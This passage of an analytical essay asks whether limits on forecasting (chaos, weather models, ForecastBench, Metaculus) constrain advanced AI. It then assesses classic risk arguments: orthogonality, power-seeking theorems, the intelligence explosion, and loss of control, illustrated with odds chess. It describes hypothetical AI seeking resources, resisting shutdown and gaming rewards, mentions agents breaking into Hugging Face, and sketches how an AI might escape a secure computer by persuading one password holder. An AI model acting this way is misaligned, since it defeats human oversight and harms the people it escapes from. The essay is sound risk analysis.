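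A commenter on the essay objected that Barak and Edelman would have to show that no long-range strategy could work, because an AI would need only one that did. Another cited a long-range plan that succeeded, the mathematician Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Hamilton outlined it long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed it. Barak and Edelman are probably right that forecasting far ahead brings diminishing returns. But someone can pursue a goal for decades using only short forecasts, as long as they can keep revising the plan.

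### Acting without a forecast

A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger's post about the calculation, complained that it describes a board with no player and so doesn't show how well anyone can play. The calculation limits how well anyone can predict the ball, but by Heninger's own account, professional players have found a way to score without predicting it, which supports the complaint. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. This keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the board.

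An agent can correct the course of a chaotic system along the way. Suppose a camera can locate the pinball to within 0.01 mm, and small magnets under the board can nudge it after each bounce. The error grows to about 0.05 mm by the next disk, where the camera measures again and the magnets correct the path. The same camera could keep this up for a thousand bounces. Without corrections, the starting position would have to be known about 5¹⁰⁰⁰ times more precisely than the final one. Because the error grows about fivefold per bounce, the controller needs only about log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of new information each time. The magnets can be weak because a tiny push soon has a large effect in a chaotic system.

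Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings unpredictably, but shaking its pivot fast enough can hold it upright. Other plans make the forecast unnecessary. A farmer who installs irrigation no longer needs to know when it will rain.

Feedback only works while the agent stays in contact with the system, because the agent's influence becomes unpredictable soon after it stops making corrections. Opponents may also be making their own corrections. AI Impacts rightly dismisses stories in which a confined AI says one sentence that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI's factories being built. Nobody could foresee every link in such a chain. But AI Impacts notes that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

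A limit on one skill is also weak evidence of limits on others. Nobody can predict coin tosses better than chance, but people can still get better at chess. People live in the same chaotic world as any future AI, yet they have learned to fly and to cure diseases by finding the parts of it that behave regularly. Chaos would leave an AI little room to surpass people only if they had already found nearly all the regularities worth using, and the continuing progress of science is a strong reason to doubt that they have.

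### The weather

Weather forecasting is a good test because the atmosphere is chaotic and forecasters keep detailed records of their errors. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI models instead learn patterns from decades of past weather.

Lee (2026) compares AI weather models with physics-based ones in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*. In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading European physics-based system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reported that its own AI model was up to 20% better than its physics-based one on measures such as tropical cyclone tracks. That December, the US weather agency began using an AI model called AIGFS, which produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing resources of the agency's physics-based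 model.

Physics-based forecasting still has an advantage in the most dangerous weather. A May 2026 study found that ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat three AI models, including DeepMind's GraphCast, at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models' training data contain few or no examples of such extremes, but the equations of physics still apply to them. AI models also depend on the older physics-based systems for much of their training data and for their estimates of current weather conditions.

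Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes forecasts that can give an extra day of warning. *WeatherNext 3* adds the latest satellite observations and predicts rain and snow significantly better than earlier global models of either type. These results show that the older models had not reached the limit of what can be predicted, but not how far away that limit is, because each result compares one forecasting system with another.

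Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful simulation at about ten days, and other estimates are closer to two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether the limit comes from the atmosphere itself or from poor knowledge of its starting state. The researchers ran GraphCast, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. With the adjusted conditions, the forecasts remained useful for up to 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33.

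Nobody could make these adjustments in advance, because they depend on knowing what the weather turned out to be. Each set of starting conditions contains millions of numbers, so some of the changes may have compensated for flaws in GraphCast instead of describing the atmosphere more accurately. The researchers tested this by giving 732 of the adjusted sets to another model, Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts also improved, but considerably less, which suggests that the adjustments did both.

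AI models may also underestimate chaos. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. An estimate of the ceiling based on how errors grow inside such a model would therefore be too high. The 30-day experiment avoids this mistake by comparing its forecasts with real weather. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), which adjusts GraphCast's starting conditions in a similar way, uses a grid with points one degree apart, about 110 km at the equator, so its findings apply only to large weather systems and not to smaller ones such as individual thunderstorms.

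Useful forecasts of large-scale weather patterns may well be possible beyond two weeks. On 4 December, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. But if errors grow exponentially, better data will extend the range only slowly.

### Elections, interest rates and other events

Researchers also test AI systems on questions that nobody can yet answer about world events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. On its scale, a forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50, and one who was always certain and always right would score 100 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

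| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Omniscient forecaster | 100 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Over 61 |
| 50% for everything | 50 |

On ForecastBench, the best AI systems have almost caught up with superforecasters, and both have covered only about 38% of the distance from ignorance (a score of 50) to omniscience (100). Some of the remaining 31 points may be unattainable for any agent. If every question were about a coin toss, for example, the best possible score would be 50. The highest achievable score on ForecastBench must be somewhere between the superforecasters' score and 100, but nobody knows where.

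Whether AI systems can forecast as well as the best people is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, objects that they rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, when they normally do better in teams.

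Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. In Yudkowsky's terms, the market looks efficient relative to all of them, but that doesn't mean its prices are as accurate as any forecast could be.

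The forecasting site Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, since people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI systems, or bots, answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest round. A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

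| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots caught up very quickly, but four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Like chess ratings, these scores compare the two sides with each other, not with the best possible performance.

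Recurring errors are better evidence that forecasts can still improve. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, lists flaws in current AI forecasters, including overconfidence, occasional misuse of probability and an inability to read some web pages. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his conclusion that the systems can still improve a lot is reasonable, because fixing any of these flaws should make their forecasts better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. Because they keep making errors in the same direction, they have not reached the limit of what anyone could know. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since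 done so.

Alexander also describes an experiment that could measure the ceiling directly. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs. Those frequencies are the best probabilities available to anyone who knows the position but not the chance events to come. An AI's distance from the ceiling, at least in Freeciv, would be the difference in accuracy between its own forecasts and forecasts based on those frequencies.

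## Which definition each argument about advanced AI needs

People who warn that advanced AI could be disastrous usually rely on four arguments. A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A machine that could design better machines might start a rapid series of improvements. And people could lose control of a machine more capable than they are. Critics often answer that no machine could be all-knowing or all-powerful, but that answer defeats only arguments that assume such a machine.

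### Any goal with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on an island and calculating the digits of pi forever.

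Bostrom's argument starts by defining "intelligence" as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He then argues that this skill can serve any end, just as a program that finds the quickest route to a hospital can also find the quickest route to a casino. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

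Some philosophers would object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging his life to satisfy it. Similarly, an agent could plan superbly but lack whatever ability people need to understand moral facts, if there are any.

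This defence would be harder to make for an omniscient agent. If there are moral facts, an agent that knew every fact would know those too. Anyone who also believes that knowing what is right always motivates people to do it would then expect an omniscient agent to behave well. Bostrom can reject that second belief, as David Hume did, but he doesn't have to if the agent is merely much better at planning than people are. The thesis also doesn't depend on unlimited computing power. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis both for AIXI and for agents that could physically exist.

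The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from this claim to a much stronger one about what AI will probably be like, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom makes the distinction himself, but he also suggests that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That claim is about engineering and doesn't follow from any definition of intelligence.

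Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, disputes the engineering claim in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He accepts that a very capable machine could have a bizarre goal, but he doubts that engineers will build the intelligence first and choose the goal afterwards, because they usually produce both together. If they train a cleaning robot by rewarding it for removing dust, for example, it may throw away dusty valuables or rip open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want such a robot, so its designers would have to improve its goals before they had a product. Garfinkel admits that this protection is weaker for a job like planning a city, where a system could seem to be doing well while its mistakes went unnoticed.

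### Why most goals make resources useful

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The five he lists are surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi can't do so while switched off, and it can calculate more digits with more computers. Even a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources so that it could keep rechecking that it had made 32.

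To act on these reasons, an agent has to see how the means lead to the end. People can see this, so the argument doesn't require omniscience. An omniscient agent would have fewer of these goals, since it couldn't benefit from learning or thinking better. Ordinary agents don't always benefit either. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

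How much an agent gains from expanding also depends on its rivals. Bostrom makes his strongest claims about a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition. If other agents are equally powerful, or have already taken the available resources, expanding may not be worthwhile. He says that nobody fully understands how such competition would change the argument. The case for unlimited acquisition therefore requires an agent to be far ahead of its rivals, but not perfect.

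Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove parts of this thesis. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in certain environments that an agent can observe completely, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open. Real AI systems aren't optimal, so in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli looked for a result that didn't require optimality.

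In an example based on the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he can reach either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the apple and the cherry. Death has the highest value in two of them, so a perfect agent would go right in the other four. With 99 kinds of fruit instead of two, death would have the highest value in only 1% of the possible assignments.

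Much less capable agents show the same tendency. Suppose a program takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and goes left only if the number is 1. It survives on five of the six settings. A program that ignores its settings and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time. Turner and Tadepalli call both programs *retargetable*, because some fixed rearrangement of the settings turns every choice of death into a choice of survival. A program that always goes left isn't retargetable. They prove that if a program is retargetable, at least as many variants of any setting favour survival as favour death.

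The theorem therefore requires no intelligence, which makes it very general but limits what it can show. A program that picks outcomes at random usually keeps Pac-Man alive, but nobody would say it was seeking power. The result comes from counting settings and weighting them equally, much as the no-free-lunch theorems weight all problems equally. Engineers don't choose settings at random. Garfinkel points out that most possible combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane have at least one window open, yet aeroplanes don't fly with their windows open. Predicting what an AI will pursue requires knowing which goals its training is likely to produce.

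Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The theorem about Pac-Man concerns survival and keeping options open, which is very different from the third claim.

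An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with resources more directly. It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent tries to maximise the total utility it gets from them. The agent is willing to strip resources from any region it doesn't care about. This would be very bad for anyone living there, but the model doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent to where people live.

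Thorstad also objects that such theorems are meant to describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity, but represent them with simple models that psychologists consider inadequate for human thought, and leave out moral understanding. He is right that the theorems don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe. But his bank example doesn't show that AI will be safe, because his scruples come from his other goals, and the dispute is about whether an AI would have similar goals.

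### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's 1965 argument begins with a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

An intelligence explosion could start with a less capable machine than Good assumed, one that was better than people at AI research even if it was worse at everything else. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 already chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts who tried the same tasks, although choosing experiments is only part of AI research. Omniscience would rule out an explosion, because a machine that already knew every consequence of its beliefs could not improve its reasoning.

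Being better than people at design isn't enough, because improvements might become harder to find. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's score on some scale of intelligence, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before:

| Each gain compared with the last | Total gain after 10 redesigns | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 20 points | The total never exceeds 20 |
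| The same size | 100 points | The total grows steadily |
| One and a half times as large | 1,133 points | The total grows faster and faster |

The speed of each redesign matters too. If the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, even gains of constant size would add up to an unlimited total within two years. In practice, the sequence would end, because researchers and machines would still have to make chips and wait for experiments to finish. A task may also leave little room to improve on current performance.

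Whether growth looks explosive also depends on the scale. A machine that gains 10 bits of optimisation power with every redesign improves steadily in bits, but each redesign also lets it hit targets 1,024 times smaller, which sounds much more dramatic. A ranking from worst to best couldn't distinguish steady from accelerating growth. This argument therefore needs a scale with a meaningful unit, whereas orthogonality needs only that some agents plan better than others.

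Economic output is one such scale, and Garfinkel uses it to discuss how fast AI might change the world. Research currently depends on people, and the number of people grows slowly whatever the economy produces. If machines did the research, output could pay for more machines, which would do more research. In 2020 he gave at least a one-in-three chance that change would eventually become radically faster, and less than a 5% chance that such a transition would take two years or less. He said he didn't really know where his numbers came from.

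Garfinkel also questions the usual starting point, which he calls the "brain in a box", where AI has little effect on the world until someone suddenly builds a machine about as capable as a person at everything. He thinks it more likely that AI systems will gradually become able to do more tasks. By the time one machine could do everything a person can, machines would already be much better than people at most things. Progress could still be very fast, but people would have more chances to notice problems and would have other AI systems to help with them.

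### Is "optimisation power" too vague?

Garfinkel thinks arguments about AI risk are hard to assess because they use "slippery" concepts such as intelligence, goals and optimisation power. He compares these arguments to the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. Everyone knew the conclusion was false, but nobody could clearly explain the mistake until mathematicians developed ideas such as infinite sums. If the conclusion had been less obviously false, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

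Yudkowsky's formula gives optimisation power an exact meaning once someone has chosen a preference ordering and a default distribution. But an agent can raise its score by becoming cleverer, becoming richer or facing a larger outcome space. The claim that a machine will use its optimisation power to increase its optimisation power could therefore mean that the machine discovers a better algorithm, or just that it earns money and rents more computers. There is no reason to expect the same returns from both.

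Garfinkel's complaint is therefore serious for the intelligence explosion argument, which depends on the size of the returns. It matters much less for orthogonality, which needs only a rough notion of planning ability. Garfinkel compares the case for concern to a mathematical proof with gaps, whose theorem may still be true. His estimate of the risk of an existential accident fell roughly tenfold, but he still favoured putting more resources into AI safety.

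### Do the arguments use one word for two things?

An argument *equivocates* if it works only because a word changes its meaning halfway through. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this charge against the case for AI risk, which they reconstruct as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
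2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence". The first premise, which covers both the intelligence explosion and the loss of control, uses *general* intelligence, something like human intelligence but more of it. The second uses *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the two premises use different senses of the word.

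Müller and Cannon argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout would make one of the premises false. A program that only looks for good chess moves has no information about the world outside the board, so it is no threat. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and consider, for example, what its opponent might do away from the board. They compare the first program to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and the second to a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But a machine that could step back from the game could presumably step back further and ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

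Müller and Cannon imagine an extremely advanced Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances, but they don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the line isn't arbitrary. He distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be less likely than a fool to believe it. The Go program could also consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", and the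 promise doesn't affect the number of wins, the program will correctly conclude that keeping it isn't better.

A machine could even reflect on its final goal without giving it up. If a paperclip maker considered whether to protect ecosystems instead, it would have to judge the change by some standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

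This reply assumes that "better" means better by the agent's own standards. If some goals are objectively better than others, a superintelligence might discover that too, and Häggström concedes that this leaves some questions open. Müller and Cannon had already complained that people who rely on moral relativism should say so and defend it.

The charge of equivocation still fails, because the argument for risk requires only that some very capable machines might not reflect on their goals, or might reflect and end up with goals that are still harmful. Müller and Cannon point out that people do sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, but this shows only that a general intelligence can do so. A con artist can understand honesty well enough to imitate it without wanting to be honest. Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, is both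 instrumental and general, so it can be used in both premises. Müller and Cannon are right, though, that those two premises don't establish a large risk without evidence about which goals AI systems will actually have.

### Losing control to a more capable agent

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more detailed version of the final argument, which Thorstad sets out as six claims about the world by 2070:

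1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and can pursue goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones with the right goals than ones with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost its power altogether.
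6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

None of these claims mentions omniscience, and the first is about power as much as intelligence. For the fifth to come true, AI systems would need to outperform the people trying to stop them in whatever activities decided the outcome. Being cleverer than any individual might not be enough, since the opposition could include governments, armies and other AI systems. Relative efficiency isn't necessary either, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, didn't have it.

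In Steven Pinker's phrase "God-like omniscience and omnipotence", the charge of omnipotence matters more here, because even a machine that knew a great deal would need some means of acting on its knowledge. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a related objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think people on both sides of the debate tend to treat AI like a separate species, when it has more in common with electricity or the internet. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its surroundings, and argue that people can limit its power even as its capability grows.

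One answer is that a dangerous agent only has to be more powerful than whoever is trying to control it, not all-powerful. Another is that an agent can use its capability to get power. It can earn money, find weaknesses in computer systems or persuade people to help it, and companies may hand it power because doing so is profitable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI a mere tool like earlier technologies.

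These answers explain how a machine without much power could gain some, but not how much it could gain before somebody stopped it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good one to the assumption that the more intelligent side always ends up in charge. Corporations can do far more than any individual and also seek power, yet, as *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* observes, people have so far kept the problems they cause within bounds. Whether a much more capable AI would be different depends partly on how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, which chess players have tested in a small way.

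### Chess with missing pieces

In *odds chess*, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, plays it against people on the website Lichess. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela's total passed a million games in December 2025, and it played almost 700,000 of them without a queen.

Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports the results of matches between Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best chess players, and three versions of Leela. All three matches were fast, with a few minutes per player for the whole game in blitz and even less in bullet. The table also gives Leela's starting material as a share of Nakamura's, using the traditional values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

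| Leela's missing piece | Leela's material as a share of Nakamura's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 92% | Leela won 14–2 at blitz |
| Rook | 87% | Leela won 9.5–4.5 at blitz |
| Queen | 77% | Draw at bullet |

Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference than it did. Other strong players have done no better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. After 300 games, mostly against International Masters, who rank just below grandmasters, Leela had scored over 86%.

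Leela starts with a piece missing, so an omniscient opponent would almost certainly beat it every time. Leela wins because its opponents make mistakes, and it chooses moves that make mistakes more likely. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping up tension. Leela often has to make its position even worse to get chances to win, for example by giving away a couple of pawns. In one month, playing without its queen's knight, it scored 1,034.5 points from 1,123 games.

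A program that knew only the result of perfect play couldn't choose between Leela's losing moves, just as an endgame table gives no basis for choosing between two drawn moves. This kind of success requires an agent to be better than its opponent, and optimality in the usual sense doesn't help.

General strength at chess did not automatically carry over to handicap games, either. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes early tests in which the engine's ordinary neural networks played much worse as the handicap grew. With a bishop missing, the network seemed to play as if the piece were still on the board, and it neglected the weaknesses caused by the bishop's absence. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) explains how the developers later trained a network specially for these games. An AI that had always had plenty of computers and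 money might similarly plan badly without them.

People can also find the engine's weak points. One player who had already beaten Leela when it played without one of its knights later beat it when it played without the other, using a 250-year-old line. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* explains that, unlike the versions that play without a queen or rook, this one follows ordinary opening theory, which works well for it as long as the position stays closed. The player knew the engine's habits, could prepare a line against them, and could try again after losing. People facing a hostile AI might have less time to study it and might not survive a loss.

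The handicaps in these games are small compared with the one an AI would face in the takeovers people imagine. Even without its queen, Leela starts with about three-quarters of its opponent's material. A program running on a few rented computers would start with far less than a millionth of humanity's resources. The games show that a large advantage in skill can outweigh a moderate disadvantage in resources, but Leela's scores fall as the handicap grows, so it would be a mistake to assume the same holds for an enormous disadvantage.

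### From contests to open conflict

Games allow a fair comparison of skill because somebody fixes the rules and resources in advance. In a real conflict, both sides would try to change them. Leela can't buy back its queen or pay its opponent to resign, but an AI in the world could use its first successes to obtain more computers and helpers. This could make a small initial advantage in skill much more important than it is in chess. The AI might not need many helpers at first. To leave a secure computer, it might need to persuade only one person with the right password, whereas a politician has to persuade a large part of the public.

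The defenders would also have more options than Nakamura, who had to play alone and within the time limit, and couldn't switch Leela off or call off the match when he began to lose. Leela could also practise as often as its developers liked, because every game ends with a clear result and nobody is hurt. An AI couldn't practise taking over a country that way, and simulations would teach it only as much as their designers or the AI itself knew about how countries work.

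The most important missing option may be outside help. If Nakamura had been allowed to use an engine as strong as Leela, the difference in skill would have disappeared, and with an extra rook he would almost certainly have won. People trying to control a very capable AI would also want help from other AI systems. Garfinkel expects such help to exist if progress is gradual and many advanced systems are in use, but it would protect people only if those systems were strong enough and really on their side.
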